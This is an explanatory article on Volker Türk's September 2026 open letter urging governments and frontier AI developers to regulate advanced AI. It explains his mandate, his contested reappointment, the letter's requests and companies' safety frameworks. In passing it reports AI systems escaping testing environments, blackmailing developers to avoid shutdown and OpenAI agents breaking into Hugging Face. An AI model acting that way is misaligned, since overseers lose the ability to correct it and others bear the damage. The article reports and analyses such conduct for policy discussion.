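# Volker Türk's September 2026 letter on frontier AI

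## The UN rights chief and the week before the letter

On 14 September 2026 Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, sent an open letter about artificial intelligence to governments and to the companies that build the most advanced systems. He told them that the world was close to irreversible change and that rules companies write for themselves would not be enough. Türk cannot order a government or a company to do anything. He can only try to persuade them, so his office and his standing with the governments he was writing to matter.

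His subject was frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People also use the term for the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write an essay, program a computer and answer a question about biology without being rebuilt for each task. As better models appear, a model that counted as frontier AI last year may no longer qualify. *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, a Reuters report by Farge, lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the top companies. China also has leading developers.

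Much of the recent worry concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and computers with little human direction. A simple chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent asked to repair a faulty program can open the files, run the code, read the error messages and try again, for hours if necessary, without needing approval for each step.

### What the High Commissioner can and cannot do

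The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member States have a vote, created the post of High Commissioner on 20 December 1993. The founding resolution, *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), makes the holder the UN official with principal responsibility for human rights, under the authority of the Secretary-General. The Secretary-General chooses the High Commissioner, subject to the Assembly's approval, for a four-year term that can be renewed once.

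The resolution mostly directs the High Commissioner to talk, advise and coordinate. The High Commissioner makes recommendations to UN bodies, holds a dialogue with all governments, gives technical help to States that ask for it, and reports every year on the work. The listed duties do not include making law, imposing fines or inspecting premises, and the resolution requires respect for the sovereignty and "domestic jurisdiction of States". It does not mention companies, so a letter to an AI developer presumably rests on a broader clause that asks the High Commissioner to "play an active role" in removing obstacles to human rights and preventing violations.

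Türk's office has no power to inspect, and this limits even its oldest work. In September 2026 he was still asking Venezuela to let his staff into its places of detention. He would also need permission to enter a data centre in California.

Türk leads the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) from Geneva. It is a different body from the similarly named Human Rights Council. OHCHR's UN staff document abuses, publish reports and, in the words of ReliefWeb's *UN Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights*, "speak out objectively in the face of human rights violations". The Council consists of 47 member States, which the General Assembly elects by secret ballot for three-year terms. They meet in Geneva for at least ten weeks a year. OHCHR staff serve as the Council's secretariat, and the High Commissioner addresses its sessions, but only the member States vote.

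Even when the Human Rights Council votes, its decisions "are not legally binding", according to OHCHR's *Human Rights Council* (2017), a booklet on how the body works. The Council can create commissions of inquiry into grave abuses, and by the end of 2016 it had created 22 such commissions and missions, including ones on Syria and Burundi. It also appoints independent experts, who may write to States and "other actors" about alleged violations, so a UN human rights letter to a private company is not strange in itself.

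Resolutions without legal force can still have effects, but slowly. UN Geneva's *human rights* page gives the example of a 2021 resolution in which the Council recognised a clean and healthy environment as a human right, and describes it as a prompt for governments to develop or improve their own legislation. What is said in Geneva usually becomes binding this way, when a national parliament writes it into law. For AI, the most important parliaments are those of the few countries where the leading companies are based.

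### A second term over American and Russian opposition

Türk is an Austrian lawyer who has spent nearly his whole career at the UN, including field postings in Kosovo and years at the refugee agency. The General Assembly approved his first appointment by consensus and with applause in September 2022, Lederer and Jordans reported for the Associated Press in *UN approves Austria’s Volker Türk as new human rights chief*.

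His reappointment was contested. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, asked the Assembly on 17 July 2026 to give Türk a second full term, and it voted a week later. The United States moved to postpone the vote, saying that States had not had a proper chance to consider the matter, but lost by 63 votes to 27. Russia then proposed extending Türk's term by only 81 days, to the end of 2026, so that the next Secretary-General could make the choice, but this failed by 71 to 19. The Assembly finally approved the four-year term by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights*. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the ten. Russia's delegate congratulated Türk and told him, "Seventy-one delegations is exactly the mandate you have", referring to the votes against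 Russia's proposal.

Some of the resistance was procedural. Guterres was due to leave office in December, and Peru abstained, arguing that a full term could constrain his successor. But the three most prominent opponents also had grievances against Türk, who had criticised Russia's war in Ukraine and Israel's conduct in Gaza and called for investigations into deaths in US immigration custody, according to Reuters' *UN assembly approves four-year extension in mandate of rights chief* (2026). Other critics have found him too mild. AFP's *Turk's term as UN human rights chief extended despite US warnings* (2026) mentions complaints that he did not take a firmer position on the treatment of Uyghurs in China or use the word "genocide" about Gaza.

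The vote made Türk the first High Commissioner due to serve two full terms. Mary Robinson got one extra year and Navi Pillay two, according to Ultes (2026) in *Vote of the UN General Assembly to reappoint Volker Türk*, a briefing from Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Türk's second term would begin on 12 October 2026, so he wrote the AI letter in the last month of his first, with four more years already secure.

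Funding for Türk's office is less secure. Jeff Bartos, the US representative for UN management and reform, warned before the vote that his government would "immediately reassess our engagement, participation, and funding". The US had already disengaged from the Human Rights Council in 2025, accusing it of bias against Israel. According to *A divided vote for the UN's human rights chief*, a CIVICUS Lens analysis by a global alliance of civil society groups, the loss of US funding had forced OHCHR to cut staff.

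The vote on Türk's second term bears directly on the AI letter because the United States and China are the main host States, the countries where leading frontier AI companies are based. China voted for him, while the United States, which has legal authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voted against him. The 144 votes for him are not evidence of support for his views on AI, since the UN's account of the debate does not mention AI.

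### From Frankenstein's monster to existential risk

Türk had been warning about AI for some time before September 2026, but about somewhat different dangers. On 24 November 2025 he told the UN's annual forum on business and human rights that generative AI held "tremendous promise", but that AI systems could become "a modern-day Frankenstein's monster" without proper safeguards. AFP's *UN rights chief warns over generative AI* (2025) reports that he named threats to privacy, political participation, free expression and work, and criticised the concentration of wealth and corporate power among "a handful of players".

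In February 2026, Türk attended the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and gave an interview to the UN's news service. He named inequity and bias among the biggest human rights risks, arguing that unconscious prejudice gets built into AI systems if the data come from one part of the world and only men develop them. He compared AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where testing can take a long time because companies have to identify a new product's risks before selling it. He proposed that companies carry out human rights impact assessments, which study whose rights a system might harm, when they design, release and market AI tools.

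Türk brought up the monster again in New Delhi. In *UN rights chief* (Sharma, 2026), he says of developers with a shallow grasp of basic principles that "you develop something that you don't control anymore." His example was Myanmar, where hate speech against the Rohingya minority had spread on social media platforms. He was describing a product's effect on a society, with people doing the hating, rather than AI escaping its makers. He came closer to that later worry at the end of the interview, when he spoke of a future with wars "no longer controlled by humans".

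By September, Türk had added to his older concerns, citing examples of AI systems that get around the people in charge of them.

### The speech of 7 September

Türk opened the Council's 63rd session on Monday 7 September 2026 with a survey of human rights around the world. It was his first address to the Council since winning a second term. The speech lasted about half an hour and covered the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, the fighting between the United States and Iran, executions, hunger and the climate. Roughly a tenth of it was about AI.

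He began that passage by asking why so little had happened when nearly everyone agreed that AI needed governing. "Delay only benefits the massive tech companies, their owners and enablers," he said. He then said, in the lines that most reports quoted, that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI" and that the freedom they talk about is "little more than the freedom to exploit our data". Raja (2026), in *UN*, reported for the Third World Network that Türk also welcomed two new UN initiatives, a Global Dialogue on AI and an independent scientific panel, along with steps by the European Commission on online platforms and by South Korea on AI.

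In the UN's transcript, *HRC63* (2026), Türk then says that he shares "the concerns of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk". He considered an AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. He called for an "all-out effort" to put "cast iron guarantees" around the safety and security of AI "before it is too late". He also promised to write to AI companies within days, urging them to take the steps within their control.

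Türk made three minimum demands. He wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, which are prohibitions that hold whatever the benefits of crossing them. He also wanted independent verification, meaning testing by a competent body that the developer does not control, and much closer cooperation on security within the industry. He added that governments should consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, and that it was no surprise some people were refusing to use it.

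Türk did not spell out what he meant by existential risk, which in the strict sense refers to human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. When Reuters asked, a spokeswoman for his office said that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. She pointed to an incident in July in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Those harms would be serious, but they fall well short of existential risk in the strict sense, because a country can recover from a power cut or even a stolen election. Türk also offered no analysis of his own to support the claim of existential risk and relied on what people in the industry were saying. That is reasonable for a human rights lawyer, but it means his warning is only as well supported as theirs.

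Press accounts disagree about whether Türk named companies when he criticised the AI industry on 7 September. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) says that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and concludes that naming companies is something his office can do. Farge says that he named none of the powerful men. The transcript shows that he named no AI company in the passage. It is an automatic transcript and skips the parts he delivered in other languages, but the AI passage is entirely in English. The edited text in UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update* has no company names either. The mistake may come from background added by news reports, since several listed the leading AI companies near the quotation.

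### From the speech to the letter

Türk promised on 7 September that he would write. The next day, a resignation at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, set off a public outcry about AI and human survival. The outcry therefore cannot be why he decided to write, but it did change the conditions in which people read the letter, because by then the heads of several AI companies were themselves calling for a slower pace. Türk had spoken only of writing to companies, but a week after his promise he wrote to governments too.

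The dates below come from Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) and AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

- 7 September: Türk told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and promised to write to AI companies.
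- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
- By 9 September: another Anthropic employee, who kept his job, publicly backed the warning.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking AI companies to slow down together so that safeguards could catch up.
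- 12 to 14 September: leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI expressed agreement with Amodei's proposal.
- 14 September: Türk sent his open letter to States and AI developers.

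## What the letter says

Türk sent the letter to governments and AI developers together, shared it with the press and published it on OHCHR's website. Costa's *A carta do alto comissário da ONU alertando para "riscos sem precedentes"* (2026) presented the full text in Portuguese in the Brazilian magazine VC I.A. the next day. The longest account in English is the UN News report that Global Issues reprinted, though AFP quotes some sentences that UN News leaves out. *В ООН призвали к срочным мерам из-за беспрецедентных рисков со стороны ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (RAPSI), gives the most detailed account of the requests. Because it is a translation, it is a good guide to what Türk asked for but not to his exact words.

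### "On the cusp of irreversible change"

Türk began by writing that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" that would affect future generations as well as people alive now. He called the race to build more powerful AI "a step change towards greater existential risks". He meant risks to every aspect of life, which is much wider than the strict sense of the term.

Translators chose different images for "cusp". Noovo Info's *Craintes autour de l'IA* (2026), a French version of AFP's report, has "à l'aube", at the dawn. El Litoral's *La ONU instó a los estados y a las empresas a movilizarse* (2026), from Argentina, has "al borde", on the edge. RAPSI has "на пороге", on the threshold, which could mislead a reader who follows AI policy, because "threshold" is also a technical term there. Companies' published safety frameworks often set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous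 capability at which the company has to add protections. Türk meant that a great change was close. He was not referring to a measured limit of that sort, and none of these versions gives a date or a test for the change.

His other complaint, in words quoted by AFP, was that the world was "almost entirely reliant on a small number of powerful companies" to make good decisions for everyone. This would be a problem even if their decisions were good, because the people who bear the consequences cannot overrule the companies.

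Türk therefore judged voluntary self-regulation, in which a company writes, applies and may change its own safety rules, "nowhere near sufficient" to deal with the harm AI already does or to stop advanced autonomous models from getting around human safeguards. According to Global Issues, he welcomed industry self-regulation in general but said governments must urgently act too.

### Failing agents and present harms

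Türk's warning about AI agents comes next in RAPSI's summary. He wrote that failures in agent-run systems could paralyse vital services, disrupt communications, destabilise critical infrastructure and strike at the heart of democratic institutions. He noted in an aside that people could also build systems specifically to do these things. The main warning is therefore about accidents. For example, an agent that manages part of a power grid could cause a blackout by pursuing its task in a way that nobody foresaw, even if its owner meant no harm.

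Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* reports that the spokeswoman who had named some of the same dangers on 7 September also said July's Hugging Face incident suggested that the abilities of frontier AI were advancing faster than the safeguards. The letter gave much of her explanation in Türk's own name. UN News mentions models that broke out of testing environments, but only as background, and neither AFP nor RAPSI quotes Türk citing a particular incident in the letter.

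Türk wrote about agents in terms of what could happen. He then turned to harm that he considered obvious already, and RAPSI gives three examples:

- Providers are moving essential services onto AI platforms in ways that make life harder for people already on the margins of society.
- The drive to build ever larger datasets, together with powerful new surveillance tools, is eroding privacy on a scale that may be irreversible.
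- Disinformation campaigns that use AI are distorting public debate, weakening social cohesion and putting pressure on democratic institutions.

The example about services could apply to a welfare office that replaces its counter staff with a chatbot. Most applicants may save time, but a person who reads poorly or has no smartphone may lose a benefit they are entitled to, even if the chatbot works as intended. The privacy example shows that Türk did not limit the idea of irreversible change to future superhuman machines, because a person cannot take back a face or a medical history once it has spread through many databases.

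Press reports differ slightly on what Türk called "not hypothetical". *ONU alerta que la carrera por la IA pone en riesgo* (2026), from Uruguay's la diaria, applies the phrase to the risks of AI, while RAPSI's longer quotation applies it to the harm. RAPSI's reading fits the examples better, since all three describe things Türk believed were already happening. The difference matters because evidence of current disinformation does not show that an agent will shut down a hospital.

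Türk also listed life, food, privacy, health and security as rights he thought were in danger. Notimerica's *La ONU insta a Estados y empresas a gobernar la IA* (2026) quotes a broader statement in its headline, that all human rights are at risk. One of the reported examples concerns privacy, and life and health can be connected to another, the failure of vital services. None of these reports explains how AI threatens the right to food. Perhaps Türk was thinking of supply chains that depend on the infrastructure he mentioned.

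Türk's letter covers both the agents and the welfare office because he wanted people to judge AI mainly by its effect on human rights. By that standard, AI safety includes protecting people, communities, institutions and future generations as well as preventing the destruction of humanity. A company with excellent defences against runaway agents could still fail that standard by selling a surveillance tool to a police state.

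### What he asked of companies

Türk told the leading companies that they were responsible for the technology and could reduce its risks immediately, without waiting for a law. His main request was that they develop, apply and keep improving a robust system of human rights due diligence across the whole sector, including agreed safety standards. Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and accounts for its harm to human rights.

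The sector-wide element is the most demanding. A company can carry out due diligence alone, by studying its own products and fixing the problems it finds. But a developer that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to a rival that tests less. Common standards would reduce that risk if every important developer applied them. RAPSI's account does not say who would write the standards or what should happen to a company that refused to sign up.

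He also wanted someone to check that companies followed the standards, to improve transparency and accountability. In RAPSI's Russian translation, he asks for "internal independent monitoring", an odd combination. He may have meant a unit inside each company that is free from pressure by the product teams, like an internal auditor. The company would still pay that unit's staff, so companies would largely be checking themselves. Alternatively, the translation may have dropped an "and", and he may have asked for both internal and independent monitoring. In his requests to governments, Türk clearly asked for outside testing.

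### What he asked of governments

Türk wrote that the few host States have "a particular obligation to require those companies to act responsibly" and to hold them accountable if they do not. Global Issues lists three things he wanted these countries to do: make companies report serious incidents, verify what AI systems are capable of, and make human rights due diligence mandatory. He also asked companies to start this due diligence now.

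The letter's most detailed request is for verification. According to RAPSI, Türk wanted independent and technically competent verification of agents' capabilities, with access to models, documentation and test environments. An outside tester who can only use the public product sees a finished model with its filters on, and may never find out what the model can do without them. Documentation shows what the developer already knows, including failures in its own tests. Access to the test environments, the simulated computers and networks in which developers try out their agents, lets the tester repeat an experiment and check whether the developer reported it correctly.

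The reported wording covers capabilities but does not mention safeguards. A test might show that an agent can break into a server without showing whether the developer's controls would stop it. An evaluator with this much access could examine both, but a government that copied the wording into law might get tests of capabilities alone, when Türk presumably wanted safeguards tested too. He also asked host States for steady and continuous monitoring of respect for human rights, which would go beyond a single test before release.

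Incident reporting would be simpler to set up, but its value depends on which incidents count as "serious", and the reports of the letter don't define the term. An agent that damages a hospital's network clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a company would have to report an agent that left its test environment, did no damage and was caught within an hour, although a regulator would learn a lot from such a case.

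Channel Africa's *UN Rights Chief demands binding controls on frontier AI* replaces due diligence with "human rights assessments", which can make Türk's request look weaker than it is. An assessment can be a single study that a company files away, whereas due diligence obliges the company to act on the findings and keep checking. The word "binding" does not appear in the sentences Channel Africa quotes from Türk, but it fairly describes what he wanted from host States, since governments normally impose requirements on companies by law.

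Türk wrote that companies in China and the United States were "at the forefront" and asked the two countries to align their approaches. Otherwise, competition between them could encourage "a race to the bottom", in which each government weakens its rules for fear that its companies will fall behind. He was asking for similar rules in both countries, not a common regulator. Even that would be hard for two rivals to agree on, and one of them had just voted against his second term.

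Türk also urged all other States to work through multilateral institutions and build global consensus on how to govern AI, because "no country can govern this technology alone". In the version that AFP quotes, he addressed companies in the same sentence and asked everyone to "chart a path for action" based on international human rights law. AFP's quotation does not name an institution, so nearly any government could act on the request, but it would be hard to tell later whether a government had done what he asked.

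The table sets out the requests. The wording on company due diligence, monitoring and access for verification is a translation from RAPSI's Russian.

| Who is asked | What is asked | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Build, apply and keep improving human rights due diligence across the sector, with agreed safety standards | Names a known process; the reports give no content for the standards |
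| Frontier AI companies | Accept "internal independent monitoring" of how they apply the standards | Unclear whether the monitor sits inside or outside the company |
| Host States | Require companies to report serious incidents | Clear duty; no reported definition of "serious", time limit or recipient |
| Host States | Secure independent, technically competent verification of agents' capabilities, with access to models, documentation and test environments | The most specific request; no reported pass mark or consequence of failure |
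| Host States | Make human rights due diligence mandatory and monitor respect for human rights continuously | Clear about legal compulsion; the reports name no model law |
| China and the United States | Align their approaches to prevent a race to the bottom | States an aim; the reports do not say which rules should match |
| All States, together with companies | Act urgently through multilateral bodies to govern frontier AI under human rights law | Gives a legal basis; the reports name no body or date |

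UN News, AFP and RAPSI report measures that a national parliament could mostly adopt without waiting for a treaty. They mention no draft treaty, no deadline and no limit on the computing power used to train a model. News stories leave things out, so this is only weak evidence that the full letter contains none of these.

### The request to slow down

None of the three reports quotes Türk asking companies to limit the pace of AI development. Global Issues says that he welcomed the proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. El Litoral's headline goes further, saying that the UN urged States and companies to mobilise "para frenar la IA" (to put the brakes on AI). But when AFP quotes Türk's call to "mobilise urgently", the purpose he gives is to govern frontier models. Governments could do that by requiring incident reports and outside testing, without limiting how fast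 companies develop AI.

The reported details of a slowdown therefore come from Amodei. UN News describes his position as continuing to make progress on AI while taking the time needed for sufficient safeguards. AFP calls the same proposal a coordinated slowdown, and Channel Africa calls it development "at a controlled pace". UN News gives a condition, that safeguards be sufficient, but doesn't say how long any delay would last or what would trigger one.

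"Sufficient" also leaves open who decides when companies may speed up again. Türk wrote in the letter that no company should be able to decide by itself "which risks the world must ...". Given that he also welcomed Amodei's proposal, he seems to favour a slower pace, with an outside judge of when the safeguards are good enough. This is an inference from two separate passages, and the reports do not quote him saying so directly.

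UN News says that Türk rejected the industry's argument that safety protections slow innovation. But it quotes him as writing that nobody should have to surrender their human rights "in exchange for claims of technological progress", which is a slightly different point. It means that he would accept some delay to protect people's rights, not that protections don't slow innovation. The word "claims" suggests that he also doubted some of the promised benefits.

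### The generation now entering adulthood

Türk called the present a "watershed moment" and wrote that AI's effects depended on what companies and governments did next. AI could go on spreading disinformation and automating work in ways that deepen inequality, or it could help tackle the climate crisis and cure diseases.

Türk ended the letter with "the generation now entering adulthood", who would live with the results of today's decisions without having had a say in them. He argued that the rest of society owed it to them to decide in the open, keep young people's rights in mind and show "the humility that the scale of this undertaking demands".

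Young adults are not the only people without a say. A 50-year-old in Brazil also cannot vote in US congressional elections and has no seat on an AI company's board. But younger people will probably live with the consequences for longer. The passage also makes a practical demand for openness. If companies keep their test results and incidents secret, voters of any age cannot judge whether their governments are doing enough.

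### Changes since the speech of 7 September

Türk wrote to the companies, as he had promised, but he made more requests of governments. This fits his low opinion of voluntary rules, since only a government can compel a company to open its models to an outside tester.

His tone towards the industry also softened. In Geneva he had attacked a "handful of men" and the tech companies that profit from delay. Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* also quotes him mocking the hype, saying "we are repeatedly told" of AI's unimaginable computing capacity. In the letter's reported passages, he wrote instead of "a small number of powerful companies" and welcomed a proposal from the head of one of them. He may have thought insults would not help a letter asking for cooperation. Amodei had also not yet published his essay when Türk gave the speech, so there was less to welcome.

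Türk also changed his requests. He asked for independent verification in both the speech and the letter, and the letter adds the details about access. According to reports of the letter, he also asked for incident reporting and mandatory due diligence, which were not among the three minimum demands in the speech. Red lines were the first of those demands, but UN News, AFP and RAPSI do not mention them in their reports of the letter. If Türk did leave them out, he dropped the request that would have specified most plainly what companies must never build. The agreed safety standards could include such prohibitions, but they could equally consist of test procedures and paperwork.

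In the speech, Türk had also appealed to countries in AI's supply chains, which would include the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the letter, he reportedly singles out only the countries that host the companies. Supply-chain countries would fall under the general appeal to all States, although some of them have more influence over frontier AI than most governments do.

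## Voluntary self-regulation and the harms already occurring

The voluntary self-regulation that Türk judged insufficient is not backed by law. Under binding law, a parliament or regulator writes the rules, and a company that breaks them can face a fine or lose the right to sell its product. Many industries combine the two through co-regulation, in which the State sets a duty, companies help write the detailed rules for meeting it, and a regulator can act if they don't comply. The European Union does this for general-purpose AI, with a code of practice that companies may sign to show how they meet their duties under its AI Act.

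### How a safety framework works

Frontier companies regulate themselves mainly through safety frameworks built around capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

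Anthropic's rule on AI that does AI research is a useful example because the company announced in November 2026 that it had reached the rule's threshold. The steps below come from the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since amended slightly.

1. Anthropic names a capability that it considers dangerous. In this case it is AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Faster AI research would bring every other danger sooner, including AI that helps people make biological weapons.
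2. Staff test the models, gather other evidence and write a Risk Report every three to six months.
3. If the company decides that it has reached the threshold, it owes a set of safeguards. These include ambitious research projects on security, logs of all critical development work that AI then searches for signs of trouble, and systematic tests of how its models behave.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and a separate body of trustees must also approve.
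5. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees.

Nobody outside Anthropic's governing bodies has a vote at any of these steps. An outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers AI this capable and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report. The reviewer can publish criticism but cannot stop a release.

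The threshold is also much harder to apply than a speed limit. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably fell short. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But with that much room for judgment, Anthropic could also have waited another few months before saying anything.

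OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, follows similar steps. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI that improves itself) and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". It promises safeguards before releasing a model that reaches "High", and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before release, staff must make a written case that a model is safe enough, and an internal governance body must accept it.

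Some of the safeguards at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic has similar clauses.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, tried to solve this by making the same promises together. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company set for itself. There was no penalty for breaking these commitments. They probably did lead to some frameworks being written, but the promise to stop has lasted less well, since Anthropic removed the equivalent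 from its own policy less than two years later.

### Türk's argument, step by step

Türk did not lay out a formal argument against self-regulation, but his letter and his speech of 7 September contain the parts of one:

- AI is already harming people.
- The companies that build it profit from moving fast.
- Those companies write their own safety rules and can relax them.
- Voluntary self-regulation therefore cannot be enough.

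Others shared Türk's view. On the day of the letter, the American campaign group Fight for the Future said in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the industry could not regulate itself, and called for strict regulation. The Institute for Human Rights and Business wrote in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* of responsibilities "that voluntary self-regulation alone cannot discharge".

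The word "alone" matters because Türk welcomed self-regulation and wanted governments to add to it. A company that disagreed with him would have to show that safety frameworks are sufficient by themselves, not just that they do some good.

### Three present harms and who caused them

Türk listed harms to public services, privacy and public debate. The press reports of his letter give no actual cases of these harms, but there are well-documented cases of each.

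The Dutch childcare benefits scandal remains the clearest example of such harm in public services. Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud and made many of them repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning system to pick out risky applications, and one of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality data. The software was only part of the cause, because officials also had a policy of demanding the whole benefit back over small errors, which would have ruined families even without the software.

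This system was much simpler than a frontier model, and a government built it, ran it and ignored the complaints. No safety framework in California would have made a difference. A chatbot at a welfare office today might involve a frontier developer, but the office would still decide whether to keep a human at the counter.

In the surveillance case, the private company Clearview AI collected more than 30 billion photographs of people from the internet without asking them, and it sells face searches to police and intelligence services. The same Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview replied that it had no customers or place of business in the EU and called the decision unlawful. Earlier fines elsewhere in Europe had not changed its behaviour, which suggests that binding law alone may not be enough. A specialist developer and its government customers caused this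 harm together. UN human rights experts have warned that arbitrary digital surveillance has become increasingly normal around the world, according to JURIST's *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies*.

Frontier companies are more closely connected to the disinformation. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for paying clients. Claude wrote comments and chose when each account should like, share or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but Anthropic found that none of the content went viral. Reach is a poor measure of whether anyone changed their mind, so the case is better evidence of an attempt to manipulate people than of an effect on them. The practice has continued. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports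 that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It also mentions new patterns of misuse in surveillance.

In this case the operators and their clients deceived people, but Anthropic's product made the deception cheaper. Anthropic also found the operation and banned it, which an outside regulator would have struggled to do without access to the company's records. The case that comes closest to a frontier developer causing harm directly is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as Euronews (2026) described it.

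AI is already harming people, as Türk wrote, but the Dutch and Clearview cases give little support to his conclusion about frontier companies. Neither perfect self-regulation at OpenAI and Anthropic nor a new law aimed only at frontier developers would have affected either case. Governments caused or paid for much of the harm, but most of Türk's reported requests to them concern how they regulate companies rather than how they use AI themselves.

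A better argument for his conclusion is that the safety frameworks mostly don't cover the harms he listed. Anthropic says its policy focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy, a set of rules for customers. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its framework and moved it to its other policies. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation that September, meaning AI that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings.

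Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic has focused on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy and paid too little attention to the harm current AI can do, including ordinary chatbot errors. Claude's misuse in fraud schemes and in the theft of Mexican government data partly supports her argument. But having a framework about catastrophes doesn't mean a company does nothing about fraud. Anthropic's October 2026 update, for example, gathered its scattered rules on fake accounts into one section. Companies do promise less about current harms than about catastrophes. Anthropic publishes a regular Risk Report about biological weapons, but it has not promised to report on whether its models make it harder for poor people to claim benefits.

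### The reward for moving fast

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned that both companies were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety, Fortune (2026) reported. One former employee's impression would not prove much by itself, but Anthropic describes similar competitive pressure. It argues in its policy that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

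Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group in San Francisco, describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives everyone a reason to loosen them further.

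Good intentions do not seem to remove the pressure. In November 2026, less than two months after Amodei's essay on slowing down, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before.

Incentives can also distort the measurements. Under Anthropic's old rules, reaching a higher threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason to overlook that it had reached one. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's own reasons for changing the policy. This awkward admission supports Türk more than most of what his allies have written, because the stricter a voluntary rule is, the less one can trust a company to admit that the rule applies.

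Speed also carries commercial risk, because a company whose model caused a disaster could lose its customers and face ruinous lawsuits. Businesses also pay for reliable software, so some safety work brings in revenue. But a company would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and the rest would fall on people who never bought anything from it. The commercial motive for safety is therefore weaker for rare accidents that would harm everyone than for errors that customers notice.

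By September 2026 the companies were not deciding entirely alone, because the US government had restricted some releases that summer. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Türk's description of a world "almost entirely reliant" on a few companies was therefore somewhat out of date, at least for those models. But Fortune describes the government as acting with few rules and little transparency, which a human rights official would be unlikely to want in place of corporate discretion.

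### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed language describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong protection against hostile States stealing its models moved into the second group. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others kept developing, the world could become less safe, because that developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

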